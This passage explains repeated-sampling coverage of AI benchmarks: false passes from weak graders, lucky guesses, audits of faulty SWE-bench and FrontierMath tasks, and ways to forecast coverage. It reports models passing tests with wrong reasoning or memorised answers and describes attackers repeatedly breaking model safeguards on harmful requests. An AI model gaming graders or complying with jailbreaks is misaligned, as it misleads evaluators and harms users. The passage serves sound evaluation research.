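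Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write more fragile programs. But some of the increase in weaker models' share of false passes would follow from the error formula even if all models made the same kinds of mistakes, because fewer of a weaker model's attempts are correct. Suppose a grader passes one wrong attempt in 1,000 and never fails a correct one. If p is the chance that an attempt is correct, about 0.1% of passes are false on a task with p = 0.5, 9% on a task with p = 0.01, and half on a task with p = 0.001.

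This also explains why the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts allowed, even though no attempt used information from the others. The easy tasks pass early, usually with correct programs, so the tasks that have not yet passed are the hard ones, where false passes are more common. The rise was steep for Llama-3.1-70B and much more gradual for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

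They also weighed the harm of a false pass against the benefit of a correct program. When the harm was four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the comparison, even with free computing. This limit applies to the usefulness of the first program to pass, not to coverage, because a task whose first pass is false may have a correct program later in the record. An evaluator who finds one false pass should therefore check the task's other passes before moving it back to the unsolved group.

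The researchers could detect these errors only because they had a second, stricter grader. With the basic tests alone, they would have counted every false pass as a solve. The extended tests may also miss some faults, so the true error rates could be higher than the measured ones.

### Lucky guesses

When answers are short, a model can match the answer key without solving the problem. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing succeeds at least once in ten attempts 94% of the time. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, each guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, so guessing succeeds at least once in 1,000 attempts 63% of the time, the same figure as in the table.

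Guesses can be much better than random because benchmark answers tend to be common numbers. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*, tested this on the 128 MATH problems that Brown and colleagues had used. For every problem, their guesser gave the same list of the most frequent answers in the benchmark's training set. A list of 1,000 answers contained the right one for 73% of the problems. Pythia-160M needed 10,000 attempts per problem to reach 57%, so its improvement with more attempts is poor evidence of hidden mathematical ability.

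Yona and colleagues propose subtracting the baseline and rescaling what is left:

normalised coverage = (model's coverage − guesser's coverage) / (1 − guesser's coverage).

A value of 1 means full coverage, and 0 means no better than the list. Every Pythia model fell below zero. Llama-3-70B covered 97% of the problems in 1,000 attempts, compared with 73% for the list, so its value is (0.97 − 0.73)/(1 − 0.73), or about 0.89. But most of its advantage came early. Ten of its answers followed by 990 guesses from the list covered 91% of the problems, so the model's remaining 990 attempts added only six percentage points more than blind guessing would have.

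On a set of factual questions about people, places and other entities, the list overtook the models at large budgets. Part of the reason is that a list never repeats an answer, while a model often does. The list also has an unfair advantage because it is based on which answers are common in this particular benchmark. A negative score therefore doesn't prove that a model was guessing. To check for guessing, Yona and colleagues read ten attempts by Pythia-12B that ended in the right answer, and found wrong reasoning in nine. In one of those nine, about two cyclists riding towards each other, the model made up a travel time and set up an equation whose solution isn't 5, but still gave the correct answer of 5 miles.

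Brown and colleagues had made a similar check with a more reassuring result. They read 105 correct attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K and judged the reasoning valid in 96. On the five problems that the model solved in at most 10% of its attempts, they read 15 attempts, of which 11 were valid, one was invalid and three matched an incorrect answer key for the horse-racing problem. So rare correct answers can come from real reasoning. But this only partly answers Yona and colleagues, because the check used a stronger model on an easier benchmark and included few attempts from rarely solved problems, which matter most here.

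A team can remove most lucky guesses by counting an attempt as solved only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. In the error formula, p then refers to attempts with valid reasoning, and a lucky guess becomes a false positive that the grader should reject. But people are slow to grade reasoning, and a second model used as a judge has its own error rates.

Some benchmarks avoid the problem by design. In formal mathematics the proof is the answer, and a proof checker examines every step. The research organisation Epoch AI designed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so that most answers are large whole numbers or complicated expressions. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) points out that evaluators can therefore sample repeatedly without much worry about lucky guesses.

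### What the audits of 2026 found

As models improve, faulty tasks make up a larger share of the tasks left unsolved. If faulty graders make five of 100 tasks impossible, those five are a sixth of the unsolved tasks when 30 remain and half when ten remain. Recent audits suggest that faulty tasks already make up a large share of the unsolved tasks on some well-known benchmarks.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software issues that OpenAI selected in 2024. Three engineers had reviewed each candidate so that tasks with unfair tests could be removed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description of about 82 tasks (59.4%).

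More than a third of the 138 tasks had tests that accept only a particular implementation. In one, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the task description, so a correct fix with a different function name fails. Nearly a fifth had tests for features missing from the description. One such task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two other faults because the original programmer fixed all three together.

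The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, and the best published score at the time left 19% unsolved. The two groups overlap only partly, because models sometimes pass faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description did not, and correctly identified the software version that introduced it. The model had evidently seen the release notes in training. Such a pass counts as a success under the grader, but it reflects memory of the project's history more than an ability to fix the fault from the description.

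OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents then reviewed these, with a researcher making the final judgment, and classed 200 as broken. A separate team of engineers counted 249 broken tasks.

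Most of the faults make tasks too hard, but the engineers also marked 9.4% of the benchmark as having tests that an incomplete fix can pass. The agents chose that label for only 4.1%. Top scores on the benchmark had reached 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, at least a tenth of all tasks must be both broken and solved. Broken tasks can therefore be counted as either solved or unsolved.

The largest revision was to the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Epoch AI reports that early second reviews of a random sample of problems found errors in about one in 20. In May 2026, it announced on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the final figure as 42% of problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, fixed 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

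These errors undermine an earlier estimate based on repeated attempts. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled its runs of many models and guessed that even unlimited reruns would solve less than 70% of the problems. After allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, it concluded that the models probably could not solve about 20%. With errors in 42% of the problems, faulty answer keys could in principle account for the entire unsolved 30%.

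Epoch had also checked its estimate by giving GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and the model solved none. It would be expected to fail if the problems were too hard, but also if their answer keys were wrong. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports higher scores for all models and similar rankings on the corrected version. Errors that leave the ranking of models almost unchanged can therefore still make an estimate of how many problems are out of reach unreliable.

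### Whether anyone could pick out the correct attempt

A user with 10,000 attempts and no answer key still has to find a correct one. Brown and colleagues tried choosing answers to the MATH problems by taking the most common answer, by taking the answer that a separate scoring model rated highest, and by combining the two methods. As attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose to almost 100%, but the selection method that improved most went only from 40.50% to 41.41% correct.

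Majority voting stops improving with more attempts because, on some tasks, the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one. If it gives the right answer in 1% of its attempts and the same wrong answer in 30%, more attempts only make it more certain that the wrong answer wins the vote. But a few hundred attempts will almost certainly include at least one right answer, which is all that coverage requires.

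Coverage is the right measure for estimating the number of hidden solvable tasks, because the evaluator can use an answer key to identify correct attempts. Its practical value depends on whether users can check attempts themselves. Someone who can do so easily and reliably, for example with a proof checker, can get close to full coverage, but a student with 10,000 conflicting answers and no reliable way to check them can't. A false pass inflates the evaluator's count and gives the user a wrong answer that looks verified.

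### A checking routine

The tasks with exactly one solve are the best place to start, because a single mark determines whether each counts as solved. In the invented data, that means reading 12 passing attempts, and including the tasks with two solves adds only 16 more. For each attempt, the reviewer should run stricter tests if there are any, check the reasoning, and look for signs that the model had memorized the answer or passed without solving the task.

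GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath problem that no model had solved before. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the model had apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, which let it skip much of the intended work. The answer was correct, so whether such a solve counts depends on what the team set out to measure, which it should decide before reading the transcripts.

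The 30 tasks with no solves need a different check. For a programming task, the reviewer can run the reference solution through the grader, then see whether the failed attempts break on a name or feature missing from the description. For a mathematics problem, the reviewer can compare the final answers. If ten attempts give ten different answers, that looks like ordinary failure, but if all ten agree on an answer other than the key's, that is a reason to have an expert solve the problem independently. Another warning sign is a weak model succeeding where a much stronger one always fails, as in the horse-racing problem.

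Models can do much of the first screening. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, "not broken" was never the engineers' most common verdict on a flagged task. But the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so the audit can't show how many faulty tasks the screening missed. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged tasks would help estimate that number.

When the reviewer corrects a key or a test, the team should regrade every stored attempt at the task, including the passes. It should also audit both groups of tasks, since checking only the failures can raise coverage but never lower it. Suppose that in the invented data, three of the 12 single solves are false, and two of the 30 unsolved tasks had wrong keys and were actually solved nine times each. Coverage at ten attempts falls only from 0.70 to 0.69, because the errors nearly cancel. But the number of tasks solved once falls by a quarter, from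 12 to nine, and that count provides much of the information about hidden tasks.

To detect flaky tests, the team can rerun the grader on the same stored solution, which requires no new attempts by the model. If a test suite wrongly fails the reference solution on one run in ten, ten reruns will miss the fault 35% of the time, and it takes 29 reruns to catch it with 95% probability. The reruns should use the same machines as the evaluation, because a test can be flaky on some computers and not others. Brown and colleagues heard of another SWE-bench Lite task with this problem but could not reproduce it on their own machines. If a task still gives inconsistent results, the team can compute the curve with and without it.

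## How the spread of task difficulty shapes the curve

If the grades are reliable, the solve counts accurately record the attempts so far. How coverage changes with more attempts depends on how difficulty varies across tasks, especially on how many tasks have a very small chance of being solved on each attempt.

### Fast on each task, slow on the benchmark

If a set-up has a probability p = 10% of solving a task in one attempt, the chance that every attempt fails is 35% after 10 attempts, 12% after 20 and 0.003% after 100. This decay is exponential because each extra attempt multiplies the chance of failure by 1 − p. The curves that Brown and colleagues measured on whole benchmarks improve far more slowly. They are close to a power law, in which each doubling of the attempts cuts the failures by the same factor. With an exponent of 0.3, doubling the attempts removes only 19% of the remaining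 failures, and halving the failures takes about ten times as many attempts.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, asked how exponential decay on every task could produce a power law on average. Like Brown and colleagues, they fitted the formula a × k^(−b) to the negative logarithm of coverage rather than to the failure share. The two measures are almost equal when coverage is high (0.105 and 0.100 at 90% coverage) but far apart when it is low (2.3 and 0.9 at 10%), so a curve can follow a power law on one measure and not on the other.

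The explanation is that the benchmark's curve is an average of exponentials that fall at very different speeds. If f(p) is the density of the difficulty distribution, the failure share is

R(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

After a few attempts, the model has solved nearly all the easy tasks, and those still unsolved are mostly hard. The curve therefore flattens, even though each task's success probability stays the same.

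### Why the average success rate is not enough

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that coverage at k ≥ 2 attempts is always below 1 − (1 − s)^k, the curve for a single task with the average success rate s, unless all tasks are equally hard. Using the average in the single-task formula therefore overestimates coverage when difficulty varies. The proof uses Jensen's inequality. Because (1 − p)^k curves upwards as a function of a task's success rate p, its average over the tasks is larger than its value at the average p.

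*Beyond Pass@k* gives an example of two models that both succeed in half of their attempts. One has a 50% chance on every problem, so its coverage reaches 99.9% after ten attempts. The other always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, so its coverage stays at 50%.

The error is large in practice. In the invented data set of 100 tasks with ten attempts each, the average success rate of 0.376 would imply 99.1% coverage at ten attempts, but the observed coverage is 70%. Bay and Yearick calculated from Brown and colleagues' records that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems in 27% of its attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, that rate would give 98% coverage after 13 attempts, but the model reached only 82.9% after 100.

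One measure of the spread of difficulty is the variance of p divided by s(1 − s). It is 0 if all tasks are equally hard and 1 if the model always solves some tasks and never solves the rest. It was between 0.41 and 0.61 for two Llama models on GSM8K and MATH, and is about 0.53 in the invented data.

### Two distributions worked through

Suppose that success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so f(p) = 1. The integral is then

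R(k) = 1/(k + 1).

After 9 attempts, 10% of the tasks remain unsolved, after 99 attempts 1%, and after 999 attempts 0.1%. When the number of attempts k is large, the unsolved share follows a power law in k with exponent 1, although each task's own chance of remaining unsolved falls exponentially.

The hardest tasks produce the power law. If the even spread starts at p = 0.1 instead of 0, the failure share at 100 attempts drops from about 1% to about 3 in ten million, and the curve no longer follows a power law. Removing the easy tasks has a much milder effect. With an even spread between 0 and 0.1, the failure share at 100 attempts rises tenfold to about 10%, but the exponent is still 1.

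A beta distribution allows other exponents. Its density is proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1), where α controls the hard end and β the easy end. Averaging (1 − p)^k over it gives

R(k) = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + k) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + k)],

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that are not whole. As k grows, this approaches a constant times k^(−α). The value of β affects the constant but not the exponent.

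The case β = 1 shows where the exponent comes from. The share of tasks with a success probability p below x is then x^α. After k attempts, the set-up has probably solved most tasks with p well above 1/k and few with p well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of tasks with p below 1/k, which is k^(−α).

| α (with β = 1) | Tasks with p below 1% | Unsolved after 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
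|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 27.0% | 8.8% | 2.8% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 44.1% | 22.5% | 11.3% |

Bay and Yearick point out that halving the failure share requires 2^(1/α) times as many attempts. That factor is 2 for α = 1, 4 for α = 0.5 and about 10 for α = 0.3.

### The two theorems

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the same link holds for any distribution with the right shape near zero. Suppose that for small p the density is

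f(p) = C × p^(b − 1), plus terms that vanish faster as p approaches zero,

for some positive C and b. Then, for large k, the negative logarithm of coverage is approximately C × Γ(b) × k^(−b), and so is the failure share. If b is below 1, the density rises without limit towards p = 0. If b is 1 it levels off, and if b is above 1 it thins out to nothing.

Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) give a short derivation in *More Bang for the Buck*. They set z = pk, so p = z/k. For large k, (1 − z/k)^k is close to e^(−z), and the density near zero is C × (z/k)^(b − 1). Substituting both into the integral for R(k) gives C × k^(−b) times the integral of e^(−z) × z^(b − 1), which is the definition of Γ(b). Because e^(−z) is tiny once z is much larger than 1, only tasks with p of about 1/k or less contribute much.

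The second theorem is the converse. If the negative logarithm of coverage approaches A × k^(−b) as k grows, then the density near zero must approach (A/Γ(b)) × p^(b − 1), provided that the density doesn't oscillate wildly near zero and no positive share of the tasks sits exactly at p = 0. If a benchmark contains impossible tasks, the negative logarithm of its coverage therefore cannot follow a power law down to zero. But the theorem concerns the limit of infinitely many attempts, so a power law over the first thousand attempts doesn't rule out impossible tasks.

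If very hard tasks are scarce enough, the failure share falls faster than any power of k. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves this for densities that shrink at least as fast as e^(−c/p^a) as p approaches zero, where c and a are positive. Such a distribution can include tasks with arbitrarily small p, but too few to slow the decline to a power law.

Meir and colleagues report that exponents between 0 and 1 are common for language models. For any exponent of 1 or less, the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen task, R(0) + R(1) + R(2) + ..., is infinite. In the evenly spread example, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without limit even though the set-up would eventually solve every task. A team that works on each task until it succeeds can therefore use nearly all its attempts on a few tasks. Meir and colleagues prove that giving each unsolved task one attempt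 in turn solves more tasks on average for the same total number of attempts.

### How good the evidence is

To test their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues used Brown and colleagues' records of Pythia models' attempts at 128 MATH problems. Each problem's curve fell exponentially, while the average across problems followed a power law. The single-attempt success rates also had the predicted long tail towards zero. Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini models showed the same pattern when attackers repeatedly tried to make them comply with 159 harmful requests.

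Llama 3 8B Instruction Tuned was an exception. Attackers got past its safeguards on every request within their budget, so it had no long tail of nearly impossible requests. As a result, its average curve fell faster than a power law, although the curve for each request was still exponential. This supports the explanation, which also accounts for why the power law fails here.

Lucky guesses can also remove the tail of problems with success probabilities near zero. *Beyond Pass@k* describes a set of probability problems whose test answers take only 30 different values, on which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached full coverage within 8,192 attempts. Random guessing among those values would give every problem a success probability of 1/30.

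The exponential curves for single problems are weaker evidence than they look, because the unbiased estimator of coverage uses only the number of solves, c, in n attempts. When k is much smaller than n, it gives a failure curve close to (1 − c/n)^k, even if the successes came in clusters. A better test is to repeat the whole experiment and see whether each task keeps its success rate.

Bay and Yearick tested whether each task has a fixed success rate p, using published records of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had attempted 500 MATH problems 256 times each in five separate sessions. A problem's success rate varied between sessions barely more than it would by chance. The extra variation was about 0.0007 on their correlation scale, which runs from 0 to 1. A fixed p for each task is therefore an excellent approximation for this small model at one sampling temperature.

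The shape of the tail is less certain, because 10,000 attempts per problem are too few to measure a success probability of one in a million. The fitted tail below about one in 10,000 is therefore an extrapolation. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that such tails appear because benchmark designers deliberately include tasks of varied difficulty, and because researchers may be more likely to report striking patterns such as power laws. Neither reason guarantees that a new benchmark will have such a tail.

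### Another route to the same curve

Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, starts from a model that has memorized every answer but sometimes fails to retrieve it. Each task has its own chance of failed retrieval, q = 1 − p, and these chances follow a beta distribution. Because Levi's distribution describes failure instead of success, his β has the role that α had in the beta example above. Coverage is

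A × (1 − average of q^k), which for large k is close to A × (1 − constant × k^(−β)).

The factor A is the highest coverage the model can reach. Setting A = 0.95, for example, gives 5% of the tasks a success probability of zero. Levi's fits to Brown and colleagues' curves typically gave a β of about 0.35, so halving the number of solvable tasks left unsolved takes about seven times as many attempts.

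In a second version, all tasks are equally hard but the attempts are correlated, so each new attempt adds less than the one before. Levi replaces k with an effective number of attempts, 1 + 1/2^κ + 1/3^κ + … + 1/k^κ. If κ is 0, every attempt counts in full. If κ is 1, a thousand attempts count as about 7.5 independent ones, and the failure share follows a power law even with all tasks equally hard. If κ is 2, the effective number never exceeds 1.65, so the curve flattens early although every task is solvable.

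Both versions match the measured curves well, so we cannot tell from a coverage curve alone whether its slow rise comes from varied difficulty or from correlated attempts. The results from repeated sessions favour varied difficulty. If correlation within a session were the cause, a fresh session should raise the success rate on some problems and lower it on others, but the rates barely changed.

### Three stretches of a real curve

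The theorems describe a smooth distribution, but a benchmark has a finite number of tasks, N. Its failure share is

R(k) = (zero share) + (1/N) × (sum of (1 − p)^k over the solvable tasks).

Over a middle range, this sum can look very much like a power law. Bochud and Challet (2006), in *Optimal approximations of power-laws with exponentials*, show that for a power law with exponent 2, about 1.7 exponentials are enough for each factor of ten in the range. Past the decay time of the slowest exponential, the sum drops below the power law because it has no slower-decaying terms.

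On a benchmark, the failure probability decays most slowly for the hardest solvable task. Once k is well above 1/p for that task, the solvable tasks' part of the failure share falls exponentially towards zero. The curve is then flat because only the zero share, the tasks with p = 0, remains.

These stretches are visible in another invented benchmark of 100 tasks. Of these tasks, 52 have a success probability of 1/10, 24 have 1/100, 12 have 1/1,000 and 6 have 1/10,000. The remaining six have a probability of 1/100,000 in one version of the benchmark and are impossible in the other.

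| Attempts per task | Unsolved if the last six have p = 1/100,000 | Unsolved if the last six are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| 1,000 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| 10,000 | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| 100,000 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0 | 6.0 |

(Expected numbers of tasks.)

From 10 to 1,000 attempts, the number of unsolved tasks in both versions halves with each tenfold increase in attempts. Both therefore follow nearly the same straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, with an exponent of about 0.3. At 1,000 attempts they differ by 0.06 of a task, which is too little to detect, but the second version's six impossible tasks already make up 38% of its unsolved tasks. Extending the line to 100,000 attempts would predict about four unsolved tasks, which is too many for the first version and too few for the second.

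The straight line doesn't show the floor because tasks with a very small p and tasks with p = 0 contribute almost the same amount until k approaches 1/p. More generally, *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) states that n attempts per task determine only the first n moments of the difficulty distribution (the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n), however many tasks there are.

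The curve can flatten even when every task is solvable. If a model solves 70 tasks with probability 0.1 per attempt and another 30 with probability one in a million, the expected number unsolved falls only from 30.0 to 29.7 between 100 and 10,000 attempts.

The zero share comes partly from wrong answer keys and short output limits, so Bay and Yearick go too far when they attribute it to the limits of the model's ability.

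### Which tasks decide a forecast

When a team increases its budget from n attempts per task to K, a task with success probability p adds to the number solved only if all of the first n attempts fail and at least one of the later ones succeeds. The chance of this is

(1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^K.

Here are the values for an increase from 10 attempts to 1,000.

| Success probability p | Chance that the first solve comes between attempts 11 and 1,000 |
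|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 35% |
| 0.01 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 62% |
| 0.0001 | 9% |
| 0.00001 | 1% |

Tasks with p roughly between 1/K and 1/n, here between 0.001 and 0.1, matter most. The set-up has probably already solved easier tasks, and probably won't solve harder ones within the larger budget. Tasks with p far below 1/K each contribute little, but they can matter in total if there are very many of them.

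*Beyond Pass@k* reaches a similar conclusion by writing coverage as a weighted average of G(t), the share of tasks with a success probability of at least t. Coverage at k attempts is the integral of k × (1 − t)^(k − 1) × G(t) over t from 0 to 1. As k grows, the weight shifts towards harder tasks. At ten attempts, 95% of the weight falls on values of t below 0.26, and at 1,000 attempts, 95% falls on values below 0.003.

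Ten attempts per task give little information about the tasks that determine coverage at 1,000 attempts. A task with p = 0.01 has no solves in ten attempts 90% of the time and exactly one solve 9% of the time. So for each such task among the 12 that the set-up solved once in the running data set, there should be about ten more among the 30 unsolved tasks. At p = 0.001, 99% of tasks have no solves in ten attempts. Forecasting methods that fit a beta or similar distribution make up for the missing information by assuming that the hardest tasks follow the same pattern as the easier ones.

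A forecast for 20 attempts depends much less on that assumption. The tasks most likely to be solved for the first time between attempts 11 and 20 have p of about 0.07, and about half of those tasks have already been solved in the first ten attempts.

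## Forecasting coverage at larger budgets

With ten attempts per task, an analyst can measure the coverage curve only up to ten attempts. To forecast coverage at 100 or 1,000 attempts, the analyst chooses a formula, fits it to the observed results and calculates its value at the larger budget. Some methods fit a curve to coverage itself, while others fit the distribution of task difficulty and calculate coverage from it.

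### Fitting a curve to coverage

Brown and colleagues describe coverage c after k attempts with the formula

log c = a × k^b.

For a rising curve that stays below 100%, both a and b are negative. As k grows, k^b shrinks towards zero, so log c also approaches zero and coverage approaches 100%. Anyone who uses this formula therefore assumes, before looking at the data, that the benchmark has no impossible tasks.

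Two observed points are enough to fit the curve log c = ak^b, where c is coverage after k attempts per task. In the invented data set of 100 tasks with ten attempts each, coverage is 0.376 at one attempt and 0.700 at ten. The natural logarithms of these are −0.978 and −0.357, so a is −0.978. The tenfold increase in attempts multiplies log c by 0.365, so b is about −0.44. Multiplying by 0.365 twice more gives −0.130 at 100 attempts and −0.047 at 1,000. The forecast coverage is therefore 87.8% at 100 attempts and 95.4% at 1,000, which leaves about 12 and 5 tasks unsolved.

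This curve stays within 0.2 percentage points of the observed coverage at every number of attempts from one to ten. This close fit only weakly supports the forecast at 1,000 attempts, because other models also fit the same counts well but predict up to four times as many unsolved tasks.

Brown and colleagues fitted the formula to curves they had already measured. They used about 40 points spread along the whole curve, up to 10,000 attempts, so their results don't show how well a fit to the early part would have predicted the rest. Most of their curves followed the formula closely. The clearest exception was Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the formal theorems of MiniF2F-MATH. They call the results encouraging early evidence and say these laws are less exact than those that relate a model's loss to its training compute.

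### Why straight-line fits mislead

Kazdan and colleagues criticise a simpler method, which they describe as the most common one. It uses least squares to fit a straight line to the logarithm of coverage against the logarithm of k. This makes coverage a power of k, which has no upper limit. On the invented data, the line fitted to the ten observed points passes 100% at about 35 attempts and predicts 132% at 100. Kazdan and colleagues attribute the method to Brown and colleagues, among others, but the objection doesn't apply to Brown and colleagues' formula, which cannot exceed 100% when a is negative.

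Their other objections apply to both fits. Least squares treats the points on the curve as independent measurements with equal errors. But all ten points in the invented data come from the same 100 solve counts. For a single task, the solve rate c/n determines the estimated coverage at every other number of attempts up to n. The ten points therefore contain much less information than ten independent experiments would, and an analyst who ignores this will think the fit is more certain than it is. The errors are also unequal, because a hard task's estimated coverage has a much larger standard error at ten attempts than at one.

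The most serious objection is that a power law may hold only at large k. Kazdan and colleagues give the example of a failure share with two terms,

R(k) = A/k^α + B/k^β,

where A is much larger than B but α is also larger than β. The first term dominates at the start and the second one later. Suppose, for instance, that R(k) is 0.6/k + 0.05/k^0.1. The failure share falls from 65% at one attempt to 10% at ten, mostly because the first term shrinks. A power law through those two points predicts that 0.2% of tasks will be unsolved at 1,000 attempts. The true figure is 2.6%, about eleven times as many, because by then the first term has almost vanished and the second has only halved. Nothing in the first two points warns the analyst about this.

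### Fitting the difficulty distribution in bins

Schaeffer and colleagues fit the distribution of success probabilities instead of the coverage curve. They can't fit a beta density directly to the observed solve rates, because tasks with no recorded solves have a rate of zero, where the density is usually either zero or infinite. They therefore sort the observed rates into bins and choose the parameters that best match the number of tasks in each bin. The lowest bin covers success probabilities too small to measure with the number of attempts made, but the fit needs only the number of tasks in that bin, not each task's exact probability.

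They also add a third parameter, the highest success probability that any task can have. For many of their models this was only about 0.01 or 0.1, and they report needing the parameter to get good fits. They estimate it by multiplying the highest observed solve rate by (n + 1)/n. On the invented data, where the set-up solved ten tasks on every attempt, this gives 1.1, which is impossible for a probability. Kazdan and colleagues developed a sounder way to estimate the parameter, but including it did not improve their forecasts.

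In simulations with a known power law, Schaeffer and colleagues recovered the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of a least-squares fit. They estimate that least squares would need 100 to 10,000 times as much computing to match this accuracy. This is strong evidence for modelling the distribution to estimate the exponent. However, the simulations did not measure the error in predicted coverage at a given budget, and coverage also depends on the constant in front of the power law.

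Kazdan and colleagues extended the method to forecast coverage and found that it was biased. They drew 10,000 success probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, simulated 100 attempts at each task and fitted the binned distribution. The fit put too much weight near zero, which they attribute to the unequal widths of the bins. Overestimating the share of very hard tasks makes coverage forecasts too low, and the binned method consistently underestimated coverage at large budgets on real benchmarks. Binning also treats each observed success rate as the task's true probability, although a task with a true probability of 0.15 has a 20% chance of no solves in ten attempts.

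### The beta-binomial likelihood

There is a way to avoid bins altogether. If success probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, the chance that a randomly chosen task has exactly c solves in n attempts is

C(n, c) × B(α + c, β + n − c) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes a beta density integrate to one. This is the beta-binomial distribution. It assigns an ordinary probability to a task with no solves, so such tasks need no special treatment. Kazdan and colleagues, who took inspiration from Levi's earlier beta model, multiply these chances over all tasks and choose the α and β that make the product largest. The method also works when tasks have different numbers of attempts, as they do under adaptive allocation.

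An analyst can get nearly the same answer as maximum likelihood by hand, by fitting a beta distribution to the mean and variance of the success probabilities. For a beta distribution, the mean s is α/(α + β), and the variance divided by s(1 − s) is 1/(α + β + 1). In the invented data, s is 0.376 and the ratio is 0.526, so α + β = 1/0.526 − 1 = 0.90, which makes α about 0.34 and β about 0.56. With these values, the formula for the failure share of a beta distribution gives 14.2 unsolved tasks at 100 attempts and 6.5 at 1,000. Maximum likelihood gives α = 0.35 and β = 0.58, with about 13.6 and 6.1 tasks unsolved.

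The fit predicts the number of tasks at each of the eleven solve counts to within 1.4 tasks. For example, it predicts 30.7 tasks with no solves, 10.9 with one and 7.6 with two, compared with 30, 12 and 8 in the data. But the forecast is uncertain even if the beta shape is right. If the 100 tasks are random draws from the distribution, the standard error of α is about 0.06, and an approximate 95% interval for the number of tasks unsolved after 1,000 attempts is 3 to 13.

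The same model gives a forecast for each task. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) fits one beta distribution to each language model's results on 57 problems, then updates it with the record of each problem. For a task with u solves in m attempts, the chance that K further attempts all fail is the product, over j from 0 to K − 1, of

(β + m − u + j) / (α + β + m + j).

For an unsolved task in the invented data, the first factor is 10.56/10.90, or 0.969, so the estimated chance of solving it on the eleventh attempt is 3.1%. Later factors are closer to 1, because each failure makes a very low success probability more plausible. The chance that the task is still unsolved is 46% after 100 attempts in total and 21% after 1,000. Of the 30 tasks that are actually unsolved, an expected 13.9 would remain unsolved after 100 attempts each and 6.4 after 1,000.

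The weakness of the beta distribution is that two parameters have to describe both the easy tasks and the hard ones. Suppose the ten tasks the set-up solved ten times had instead been solved five times each, and all other results stayed the same. Matching the mean and variance would give α = 0.56, and the forecast at 1,000 attempts would drop from 6.5 unsolved tasks to 2.0. The results on hard tasks haven't changed, so they can't justify the lower forecast. The new fit would also predict 26 tasks with no solves instead of the observed 30. That difference should make a careful analyst suspicious, but many real misfits will be smaller and harder to notice.

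### A comparison against 10,000 attempts per task

Kazdan and colleagues tested the straight-line fit, the binned fit and the beta-binomial fit on existing records of 10,000 attempts per task. Their main benchmarks were MATH, CodeContests and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests used to test models' safeguards. Each benchmark had 100 to 200 tasks and covered three to six models. They treated coverage computed from the full record as the true value, then used each method to forecast coverage at budgets of 10 to 1,000 attempts per task from a small part of the record.

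In one comparison, the forecasts were based on 10,000 attempts in total. On a benchmark of 128 tasks, that is about 78 attempts per task, so forecasting coverage at 1,000 attempts per task means extrapolating to about 13 times the average. The researchers measured accuracy by mean squared error, the average squared difference between forecast and true coverage.

The beta-binomial method forecast coverage most accurately across the models and benchmarks. For some models, its mean squared error was more than ten times lower than that of the other methods, so its typical error was less than a third as large. The straight-line fit was particularly inaccurate and often predicted coverage above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues replaced those forecasts with 100% before computing the errors, which makes the straight-line fit look more accurate than it was, especially on a benchmark where true coverage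 is close to 100%.

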